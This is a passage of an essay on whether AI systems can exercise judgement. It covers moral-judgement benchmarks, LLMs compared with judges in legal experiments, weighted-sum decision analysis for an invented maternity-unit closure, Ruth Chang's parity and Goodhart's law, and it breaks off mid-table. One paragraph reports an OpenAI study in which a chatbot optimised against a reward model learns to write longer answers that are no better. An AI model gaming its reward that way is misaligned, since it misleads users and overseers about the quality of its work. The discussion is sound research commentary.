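In this case the difference Smith describes would certainly show. But an engineer could give the system cameras and train it to correct the records, and could do the same for the next failure, so no single decision will show whether a system judges. That would have to be tested over a long run of situations that nobody trained it for, in which its data don't match the facts. If it handled those as well as the nurse does, Smith might still be right that it does not care about the patient, but someone who accepts the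 results premise would have no reason to mind.

Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that we would have reason to object to an AI system deciding court cases, even if it could accurately predict how a good judge would decide them. The system would still reach its answer through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and Afrouzi holds that a valid legal decision has to rest on a different sort of reason. Like Weizenbaum's objection, this rejects the results premise. It is persuasive for a court, because the loser of a case is entitled to reasons as well as a correct answer, and human judges have to meet this standard too.

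### Tests of moral judgement

Dörfler and Cuthbert doubt that machine learning can deal with ethics, and ask how many examples of moral decisions a network would need. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had already tried it with 1.7 million examples. Jiang and colleagues (2021) described the resulting system, Delphi, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They collected people's verdicts on everyday situations and trained a language model to predict them. Without being given a rule about bears, Delphi said that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was okay, and that killing one to please your child was wrong.

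People rated more than 90% of Delphi's verdicts on new situations as correct. But once the public could try it, users found that it would rate genocide as acceptable if they added that it made everybody happy. A child who had learned that killing is wrong would not make that mistake. Delphi had apparently learned to associate cheerful phrases with acceptable acts, which is the kind of error Dreyfus predicted. Current models do not fail so crudely, but Delphi showed that a machine can learn fine moral distinctions from examples, and that it can score well on ordinary cases while relying on a strange pattern.

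Later models have shown subtler oddities. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, put 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. In dilemmas about breaking a moral rule to bring about a better result, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when that causes more harm. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which the human participants did not. Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about the same colleague.

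An adviser who changes sides when a question is phrased the other way round is making a mistake under any theory of ethics, but the mistake may not reveal a limit on what machines can learn. The researchers compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and found that this training was the likely source of the biases. A company that trains its chatbot differently might therefore remove them.

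Even a model with no such biases might be repeating what people usually say about similar cases. Haas and colleagues (2026) call this the facsimile problem. Their *Nature* paper, *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, defines competence as giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. They suggest testing for it with cases that resemble a familiar one but differ from it in morally relevant ways. In one, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. An imitating model may start to discuss incest because the words resemble discussions of incest, whereas a competent one would consider what it means for the child's grandfather to also be the biological father. The paper does not report how models performed on these tests.

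Other researchers mark the reasoning as well as the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 moral scenarios, each with a list of points that experts think a good answer should include or avoid, over 23,000 points in all. Models that were good at mathematics and programming were not reliably good at this test. Marking the reasoning is better than only counting verdicts, but McDowell's objection to codes also applies to a marking scheme, because an answer can't earn credit for noticing something that the experts had not thought of. The test also can't show whether the reasons a model writes down produced its answer.

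### AI judges and human judges

Courts offer a harder test because judges are expected to use judgement as well as apply legal rules. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave AI models two cases that other researchers had already given to American federal judges.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 judges an appeal in a war-crimes case and varied two things separately: whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant, and whether the papers made him sympathetic, which is legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention what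 the defendant was like.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools and got the opposite result: the students followed precedent and ignored sympathy. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same in Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), and rewording the instructions did not make it decide like a judge. According to Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85% of theirs.

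With only about 15 judges for each defendant, the true gap could plausibly be 15 or 75 points rather than 45. The finding about precedent is more secure, because Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent.

The other case concerned a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. Each judge had to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota and choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which here was the state where both parties lived.

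Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on it, gives these results:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
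| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic, and neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured that party, so the 52% in the table is not evidence that sympathy swayed the judges. Only the war-crimes experiment found that sympathetic facts drew judges away from the law.

### Did the judges err, or use discretion?

Posner and Saran point out, as Computertrends reports, that a standard leaves a judge some freedom, and that apparent inconsistency may come from judges trying to avoid a result that seems morally or socially wrong. They do not conclude that the judges were careless. On this reading, the judges have learned something from years in court that the students have yet to learn. Posner made the point in an April 2026 lecture by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to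 Human Ones?*

Error better explains the judges' decisions in the car accident case. In a summary of the experiment posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann say that judges who were supposed to use the looser standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. A judge who applies Wyoming's rule in South Dakota is more likely to be following an old habit than preventing an injustice. Judges also broke the firm rule, which left them no discretion. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, they followed the rule somewhat more often than the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like the judges, GPT-4.1, at the bottom of the table, did about as well as a coin toss, and few people would attribute its score to wisdom.

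The war-crimes case is harder. The precedent was weak, so a judge who set it aside was not clearly breaking the law, and a judge may reasonably think that mercy has some place in an appeal. But two men whose cases are legally identical should not get different results because one of them makes a better impression. The same disagreement arises over ordinary decisions at work. *The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a hypothetical executive who would lay off "50 employees in Division A" but not "Maria Rodriguez and 49 colleagues". Some philosophers would accuse the executive of bias, and others would say that the name helped the executive understand what a layoff does to a person. The preprint correctly notes that no experiment can decide between these views, because an experiment can only measure whether the name has an effect.

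Showing people what influenced their decision and asking whether they stand by it can help distinguish discretion from error. A judge who says "yes, he had spent ten years making amends, and I gave him credit for it" was using discretion, and the other side can contest that reason on appeal. If the judge is embarrassed to learn that the defendant's manner made a difference, it was an error by the judge's own standards. The written reasons in the war-crimes experiment suggest that the judges were either embarrassed by what had influenced them or unaware of it. Either way, the judges fall short of Afrouzi's standard, because the reasons they gave were apparently not the ones that decided the case.

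Their silence also helps to explain why GPT-4o behaved like a student. Posner says that AI learns the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which leave out much of what moves judges. A model trained on opinions like those in the experiment would learn that precedent matters and the defendant's character does not. In this form, Polanyi's point does apply to machines, since a system that learns from what people say will not learn what they leave out.

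A machine can learn from people's decisions as well as from what they tell it. The formulas that Dawes described imitated clinical psychologists' judgements without any account of their reasons. Someone could train a model in the same way on the facts and results of appeals, and it might well learn how sympathy influenced the judges. Whether anyone should want such a model depends on whether the judges were right, which the training could not establish. If they were biased, the model would repeat the bias in every case it was used on.

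*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which compared the sentences that models and judges proposed, also needs careful interpretation. Every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and the study suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately. They would certainly sentence more consistently, which matters when two people are convicted of the same theft. But the average sentence may be wrong, and if the right sentence in some case is four years and the average is six, a model that proposes six gets a perfect score and a judge who sees why four is right is counted as two years out.

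### What the midwives know

Some knowledge never reaches the data in any form. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of what people need to know concerns particular times and places, and that statistics leave it out. Orwell's soldier is an example. A language model could easily see the point of the story now that Orwell has written it down, but on the day only someone looking along the trench could have known that the soldier was holding up his trousers.

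Suppose the senior midwife in the invented maternity-unit case begins explaining her doubts about the forecast by saying that the main road to the larger hospital floods most winters. She can easily put this into words, but nobody had asked her to. The board can add it to the model's data that afternoon.

She also takes the phone calls at night. Women from the outlying farms tend to ring late in labour and say they are fine, and she can hear from the way they pause for breath that they are not. She cannot explain what she hears. Nobody records the calls at present, but a system trained on recordings and outcomes might learn to detect what she hears, and might eventually do it better than she does.

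Finally, women tell her things because she delivered their sisters' children. One woman, for example, mentions on the phone that her husband has taken the car. A recording system could not collect this knowledge in advance, because it exists only while the women trust somebody enough to talk, and closing the unit could end that trust.

This could change the board's figures substantially. The model's figure of 6 cases of serious harm per 1,000 births at the unit already accounts for any harm the midwife prevents by phone. Its figure of 4 per 1,000 for the larger hospital comes from places where most women live nearer and ringing late matters less. If losing her ability to recognise a late call added 2 cases per 1,000 births among these families, the forecast for closure would rise from 4 to 6. With 500 births a year, that is 3 cases, the same as if the unit stayed open, so closure would no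 longer be the safer option.

She may be wrong, and she would lose her job if the unit closed. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition help to show which of her judgements are likely to be reliable. She has taken such calls for years and finds out within hours whether a woman who said she was fine was about to give birth, so the board should take her judgement of callers seriously. She has never seen a unit close, so her confidence that closure would be a disaster deserves much less weight. The board could test her judgement of callers by recording a month of calls, with the women's consent, and asking her and the larger hospital's staff to guess from the recordings how far into labour each woman was.

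## Turning values into a quantity to optimise

Even if the midwife and the model agreed on how much harm closure would cause, the invented health board would still have to weigh safety, travel and money against one another. An optimiser can help only after somebody has combined the three into one quantity.

### What an optimiser needs

Someone looking for a flat can set up the problem for an optimiser in five steps:

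1. List the options, which are the flats on the market.
2. Choose the criteria, such as rent, light and the journey to work.
3. Give each flat a value on each criterion, say from 0 for very bad to 1 for very good.
4. Give each criterion a weight for how much it matters, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Choose a rule for combining the values.

The usual rule is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight × value

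The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the criteria. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* describes such methods as "compensatory", meaning a low rent can make up for a dark kitchen. Officials use them to compare public projects. ACT Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach*, written for the government of the Australian capital, calls for five to ten criteria and warns against counting the same benefit twice.

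*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes driverless cars whose planning software chooses each movement in the same way, by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios. The weights affect how much room the car leaves a cyclist, but nobody claims that they represent a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

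Decision theorists have shown that a single number can represent someone's preferences if they meet three conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
- Continuity: a tiny change in an option never makes its ranking jump.

For a short list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to represent preferences with a number for each option. When options vary smoothly, continuity also matters. For example, a hospital manager might refuse any loss of safety, whatever the savings, and compare costs only when two plans are equally safe. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no single number can represent them across every possible level of safety and cost.

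A weighted sum also requires that the trade-off between any two criteria not depend on a third. Someone looking for a flat who would pay extra for a garden only if the flat is on the ground floor breaks that condition, although a more complicated formula might still fit their preferences.

### Scoring the maternity unit

Suppose the board asks for a new analysis that counts the journey to the larger hospital. These figures are invented too:

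| | Safety | Access | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| Closing the unit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Keeping it open | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.52 |

Closing the unit scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.71, and keeping it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.52. Nearly all of closing's 0.19 lead comes from money, because it gains 0.18 on cost, while its 0.14 loss on access almost cancels its 0.15 gain on safety. If the midwife is right that closure would not reduce harm at all, closing's value for safety falls to 0.5, and it still wins by 0.56 to 0.52. The board would then be closing the unit to save money, and it should tell the town that.

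Now let the board move weight from cost to access and leave safety at 0.5. If access has a weight of *a*, cost has 0.5 − *a*, and the totals become:

closing = 0.85 − 0.7*a*

keeping = 0.40 + 0.6*a*

The two are equal when 1.3*a* = 0.45, which makes *a* about 0.35. Above that, keeping the unit open scores higher. A member who gives access a weight of 0.2 and another who gives it 0.4 can therefore agree on every forecast and every value in the table and still vote on opposite sides. The arithmetic shows that they disagree about the weight of access, but it does not determine what that weight should be.

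Weights also depend on the scales. In the table, the value for safety falls from 0.8 for 2 cases of serious harm a year to 0.5 for 3. If an analyst had instead used a scale from 1 for no cases to 0 for ten, the values would be 0.8 and 0.7, and closing's lead would shrink from 0.19 to 0.09 with the same forecasts and weights. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, therefore treats "swing weighting" as critical. Members who use it ask how much they care about the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion, here one case of harm a year, rather than about safety in general.

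### Ruth Chang's case for parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some choices have no correct answer for the weights to capture. In her main argument, in *Hard Choices* (2017), a diner tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. The cook then adds whipped cream to the pie, which clearly improves it. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally good, the pie with cream would be better than the sorbet. But the diner may still reasonably judge that neither is better. In that case, the original pie was not better than the sorbet, worse than it, or equally good.

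A scoring system that gives two options equal scores when neither is better cannot reproduce this pattern. The pie and the pie with cream would each score the same as the sorbet, and therefore the same as each other, although the diner prefers the pie with cream.

Chang's explanation, which she also defends in *The possibility of parity* (2002), is that two options can be "on a par". This means that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is two student essays that both deserve a B. One is original but poorly developed, and the other is well written but only repeats what the class covered. They are similar in overall quality but good in very different ways.

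Parity is different from incommensurability. Chang calls two things incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. A slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement have no such unit, but the achievement is obviously worth more, so a choice between incommensurable things can be easy.

An optimiser differs most from a person when two options are nearly tied. At an access weight of about 0.35, closing and keeping the maternity unit have the same total, so one more pound of savings would decide the result. One pound would hardly sway a board member who is torn between a safer birth and a birth near home, and £20,000 might not either.

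### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

Some philosophers explain hard choices as ones in which one option is better but people do not know which. Similarly, two suitcases can feel equally heavy, even after someone adds a paperback to one of them. One is heavier, but the person lifting them cannot tell which, so there is no need to suppose a fourth relation of weight besides heavier, lighter and equal.

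Chang replies that people have authority over some of these judgements, such as which dessert tastes better to them now. If a dollop of cream is too small an improvement to notice, the cook can add a second dollop and some cinnamon. This reply is weaker than it looks, because being sure that the pie has improved is easier than judging how it compares with a sorbet. The diner's margin of error in that second comparison may be larger than any improvement the cook has made.

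Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute hard choices to vagueness. A man who is losing his hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and one more hair would not settle the matter. Similarly, one option may be neither clearly better than another nor clearly not better. Chang objects that if hard choices were only a matter of vagueness, people could properly settle them by drawing the line wherever they liked or by tossing a coin, and choosing a career that way seems wrong. Wang's examples suggest that it may seem wrong because of how much is at stake. He thinks that tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona is entirely appropriate, even if neither is better and they are not equal. It seems unfitting for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Both choices have the structure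 Chang describes, but the student has much more at stake.

Chang also has to show that such options are comparable. One of her arguments starts from the claim that Mozart was more creative than some hopeless sculptor. She then imagines improving the sculptor's work in small steps until it is as good as Michelangelo's. If no small step can turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, answers that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". It resembles the puzzle in which taking away one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. Elson's objection is a serious problem for that argument, but it does not justify the weighted sum, because completeness fails whether the options are on a par or incomparable.

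The small-improvement argument therefore shows that a lack of preference is poor evidence of a tie, but it does not prove that parity exists. How a board should respond depends on why it has no preference. If it knows too little about the options, it should look for more information, but if the options are on a par, it would face the same choice even with complete information.

### Settling a choice by committing to it

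Chang thinks that when the reasons for each option are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to something. Someone choosing between law and philosophy may commit to the financial security of a legal career. Her commitment gives that security a weight for her that it did not have before, and she may now have most reason to become a lawyer. Someone else with the same options could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and be just as rational. On this view, the weights result from the decision, but an optimiser must be given them before it starts.

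A system might predict which way the future lawyer would go. According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang answers that predicting a commitment is different from making one, just as a friend who correctly guesses that a couple will marry has not married them. Kozlovski (2023) concludes in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that people who delegate such choices give up the power to shape who they are. This objection to the cost premise would stand even if the system's choice turned out well.

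Chang's own theory limits the objection. She allows that a person may "drift" into an option without committing to it, for instance to please her parents, and that drifting is rational too. Someone who would have drifted anyway loses little by letting an AI system choose, so the objection applies mainly to people who would otherwise have committed.

It is also unclear how far the theory applies to public decisions. Kozlovski extends it to societies, which may commit to helping the worst off or to helping those who would benefit most. But a person who commits to a career lives with the consequences herself, while the members of a health board would be committing 500 families a year to a longer drive. Those families can fairly ask for a better reason than the board's choice about what sort of board to be.

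In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts a role for AI in decisions but proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and pass them to people. Wang thinks that systems built as optimisers cannot recognise them. A weighted sum always returns a winner or a tie, so it cannot represent parity. A language model can at least describe a choice as hard, as the models in the Harvard experiment did, but those models then prioritised safety almost every time.

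### Goodhart's law

Even a board that is happy with its weights has to measure what it cares about, and the measure may stop working once people rely on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens.

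In the regressional variant, the measure contains some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. If the measure is the true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves with equal spread, a plan that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. This is also the mildest variant, since the plan with the highest score is still the best bet and a careful analyst can mark its score down in advance.

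The extremal variant arises when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone has checked the measure. Hospitals with 5,000 births a year may be safer than hospitals with 500, but a hospital with 50,000 would not necessarily be safer still. Marking the score down will not correct this, because nobody has data from a hospital of that size.

Causal failures happen when someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who alters test scores to raise them, which teaches the pupils nothing. In adversarial cases, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

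OpenAI researchers measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Engineers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers treated one reward model's scores as the true measure of quality and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised the chatbot's answers harder against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, while the original model's score rose at first and then fell. The paper gives answer length as an example of how this might happen. If informative answers tend to be long, an imitation may reward length, and the chatbot learns to write longer answers that are no better.

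The true judge in this experiment was a model, so the results do not show how soon real users would have become dissatisfied. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and they advised caution about extending the results to stronger models. But the experiment clearly showed that moderate optimisation helped and that heavy optimisation undid some of the gain.

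El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage Goodhart's law describes depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Optimising the measure too far is merely useless in some cases, but does harm in those where very large errors are more common. The number of options compared also matters. Errors are unlikely to decide the result when a board compares two options, but a system that searches a million ways of arranging a region's hospitals is much more likely to find one that looks excellent because the measure is wrong about it.

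### Value capture

In cases of Goodhart's law, people still want what they wanted before, so they can notice that the measure has failed. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a change in people's values that would stop them noticing. In value capture, a person's values are rich or still forming, their surroundings offer a simplified version, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of a couple on a long European holiday who would not join a friend at the opera because it involved too few steps on their Fitbits, though they had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

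Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, applicants had to work out whether they wanted, say, a school for corporate lawyers or one devoted to social activism. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the "best" school, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Some of this was a sensible response to incentives, since employers read the rankings too. The United Nations' ranking of countries by human development is better evidence that people will pursue a number without a reward. It came with a long warning that it was a gross simplification, and no money depended on it, but governments became intent on improving their position.

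People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who counts her steps for three months and then asks whether she feels any healthier is still checking the number against what she cares about. Capture can be subtle. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth but judge each of his papers by its citation count. A health board could be captured in the same way if its members still talked about good care but came to judge whether they had provided it by the yearly score.

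Nguyen admits that capture can be voluntary and that it has benefits. People buy step counters because they want the motivation, and shared measures make it easier to explain a decision to strangers. But he argues that people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. He was miserable when he judged his rock climbing by the standard difficulty scale, and he began to enjoy it when he looked for elegant climbs instead. His argument is compatible with the results premise, since he claims that borrowed values lead to worse lives. It applies less well to public bodies, where a standard measure protects people. If every hospital chose its own definition of serious harm, a family could not find out which one was safer.

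### What a defender of optimisation can answer

A defender of optimisation can accept all this and point out that the board still has to choose, and that any choice trades some things for others. With the original weights, saving £2 million a year adds 0.18 to the lead for closing, avoiding one case of serious harm adds 0.15, and the longer journeys subtract 0.14. If value rises in proportion to the money saved, the board is treating avoiding a case of serious harm as worth about £1.7 million and avoiding the extra travel as worth about £3,100 per birth. Members might not want those figures published, but a board that votes without weights still trades harm against money, and nobody can check whether it does so consistently from year to year.

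This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to use numbers keeps a decision pure, but it does not show that the numbers existed before the vote. Someone who buys a coffee for £3 shows that it was worth at least £3 to her, but not that she had a price in mind beforehand. Likewise, if the board keeps the unit open, it shows only that it was willing to forgo the saving and accept the extra harm. It may have reached that view by committing to one of two options that were on a par.

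The analyst can also report results for a range of weights. If every member would give access a weight between 0.1 and 0.3, closing wins for all of them and they can stop arguing about the exact figure. If their weights run from 0.2 to 0.5, the vote depends on whether access deserves more than 0.35. Reporting a range removes false precision and shows which disagreements affect the result, but members still have to decide which weights are reasonable and then vote.

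Another method keeps the objectives separate. The optimiser discards any option that another option beats on one criterion and at least matches on the rest, and people choose from what remains. Wang describes researchers who did this for donated livers. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, and the distance each organ travelled. They could then show which policies to rule out, and they left policymakers to choose among the rest. As with the bullets in Denver, this spares people from arguing about bad options. It would not help the maternity board, because closing is better on safety and cost but staying open is better on access. The method also doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Wang notes that it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake as options, since the cake is better for someone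 who wants cake.

A system can learn the weights from people, as in the kidney proposal that DeVita describes. A few engineers then no longer choose the weights, and the system can reveal priorities that people act on but have never stated. Somebody still has to decide whose choices count and how to combine them. Suppose half the town gives access a weight of 0.5 and the other half gives it 0.2. The average is 0.35, at which the two options almost tie, although each half of the town thinks the answer is clear. Choices also hide parity, because a diner who has to order will pick a dish whether or not she prefers it, and the record of her order looks the same either way. What the system learns is also a measure, so it can fail under heavy optimisation, as the imitation judges did.

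The most ambitious reply concerns people who are unsure which moral theory is right. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that they should often treat this as they treat uncertainty about facts. They should estimate how likely each theory is to be true, ask how good each option is according to that theory (its "choiceworthiness"), and choose the option with the highest average:

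expected choiceworthiness = Σ probability of theory × choiceworthiness under that theory

Suppose a board member is 70% confident that the board should simply minimise harm, and 30% confident that it should put the worst-served families first. Closing the unit is better by 10 points on the first theory, and keeping it is better by 30 on the second. Closing then gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 and keeping gets 0.3 × 30 = 9, so she should vote to keep the unit, although she thinks the theory in favour of keeping it is probably false. Weighing the theories this way lets her act without pretending to be certain, and it is sensible in the same way as buying fire insurance for a house that will probably never burn down.

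Her answer depends on a unit meaning the same thing in both theories. If keeping the unit open were better by only 20 units on the second theory, keeping it open would score 6 and closing would win. Neither theory provides a way to convert its units into the other's. She could rescale them so that each has the same amount at stake between these two options, but then the more probable theory would always decide the outcome, and the method would no longer protect her against a serious wrong that she thinks unlikely. Some theories also supply no numbers, because they forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. Averaging over theories therefore replaces the question of how much access matters with the questions of how probable each theory is and how to compare their scales. Wang adds that hard choices would remain even if philosophers solved these problems. A member certain which theory is true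 could still find that, according to that theory, neither closing the unit nor keeping it open is better.

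## What hesitation does in a decision

When neither option seems better, the chair of the invented health board can put off the vote for a month. She already has the model's recommendation to close the maternity unit, but she hesitates to act on it. Her hesitation may give the board time to learn more. It may also show that the members see what the town will lose whichever way they vote, and it leaves them time to refuse. If these things matter and a machine cannot supply them, a board that simply defers to the model loses something that the cost premise leaves out.

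### Waiting for information

Suppose the board measures everything it cares about in one invented unit. Closing gains 10 if the model's forecast is right. It loses 20 if the forecast is wrong, because the midwives will have found other jobs and the board could not easily reopen. Keeping the unit open counts as 0. The board gives the forecast a 0.7 chance of being right, so closing now is worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

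That is better than 0, so a board that had to vote tonight should close the unit. But suppose an audit of earlier closures would reveal whether the forecast is right. The board would then close the unit only if it was, and the choice would be worth:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting for the audit is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses less than 6. If the gain of 10 would arrive evenly over ten years, a year's delay loses 1 when the forecast is right, or 0.7 on average, so a one-year audit is well worth waiting for.

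Real audits can be wrong. If this one is right 80% of the time, the board has a 0.56 chance of closing the unit correctly and a 0.06 chance of closing it wrongly. Deciding after the audit then has an expected value of 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4, and waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that value by less than 3.4.

An audit is worth nothing if no result would change the vote. If the loss from wrongly closing the unit were 2 instead of 20, the board would do best to close it even if this audit's result counted against closing, so it should not pay for the audit. Waiting is also worth less when people can undo a decision. A shopkeeper unsure whether to open on Sundays can try it for a month and stop.

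### When a machine should decline to answer

A machine can follow the same reasoning. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed when such a machine should decline to answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). This is abstention, in which a system passes the case to someone else. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best answer is correct, *e* the cost of an error and *d* the cost of passing the case on. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *e*, so the machine should decline when that is more than *d*, which means when:

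*p* < 1 − *d*/*e*

Suppose a misread postcode costs the post office £2 and paying a clerk to read the envelope costs 10p. The machine should pass the envelope to the clerk whenever it is less than 95% sure of the postcode, because a 5% chance of losing £2 is an expected loss of 10p. The same reasoning applies to the board. Its best guess is to close the unit, which has a 0.3 chance of a loss of 20. The expected loss from guessing is 6, so the board should wait if the loss from waiting is smaller.

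Chow's rule works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate. If the machine is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 95%, it will keep envelopes it should pass on to the clerk. Whoever sets the threshold for passing a case on must also account for the clerk's mistakes. Engineers can measure and reduce these practical problems, so hesitating in order to get information is not a special strength of human judgement.

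Chow's rule does not help when the options are on a par, since more information would not settle the choice. The rule gives a system with 99% confidence in its forecasts no reason to stop, even if both options sacrifice something that matters.

### Seeing what will be lost

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that a conflict between obligations is unlike a conflict between beliefs. Someone who thinks a train leaves at six, then reads in the timetable that it leaves at seven, drops the first belief entirely. But someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because a neighbour needs to get to hospital still owes the friend an apology, despite having done the right thing. Williams's own example was Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Williams thought a decent person in Agamemnon's place would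 feel regret even if he had acted for the best.

A weighted sum leaves no such remainder. In the board's table, gains on safety and money offset the longer journeys, and the total does not show that anyone is still owed anything. A board that sees the loss might pay to keep an ambulance in the town overnight. An AI system could suggest this too, if someone asks it what the losing side is owed as well as which side wins.

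Williams also gave a reason that someone who cares only about results could accept. In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), he argued that politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary are the ones most likely to avoid them when they are not. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and he offered no data for it. People can also regret a decision without having hesitated over it. A lifeguard who sees two swimmers in trouble should go to the nearer one at once, but may grieve for years if the other drowns.

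Observers often treat hesitation as a clue to what a person values. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), the psychologists Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro described two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do and the other only after long thought. People judged the quick man more harshly than the slow one when both kept the money, and more favourably when both handed the wallet in, because a quick choice suggested that he had no doubts.

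Hesitation can make someone look better or worse, depending on the choice they face. Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick child and either saving the hospital money or saving another child. When the choice was between a child and money, people thought less of an administrator who took a long time, even one who eventually saved the child. When it was between two children, they thought better of one who took a long time. Psychologists call the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, and the second a tragic trade-off, because it sets two sacred values against each other.

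### Chatbots that call a choice difficult

The Harvard experiment on sacred values used this distinction. In *Crocodile Tears* (December 2025), Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one trade-off of each kind and a routine one between ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. They ran each model 15 times in April 2025, for a total of 60 trials. After each choice, the model rated its difficulty. The last column shows how often each model's ratings followed the usual human order, with the tragic choice hardest, then the routine one, then the taboo one.

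| Model | Tragic | Taboo | Routine | Human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
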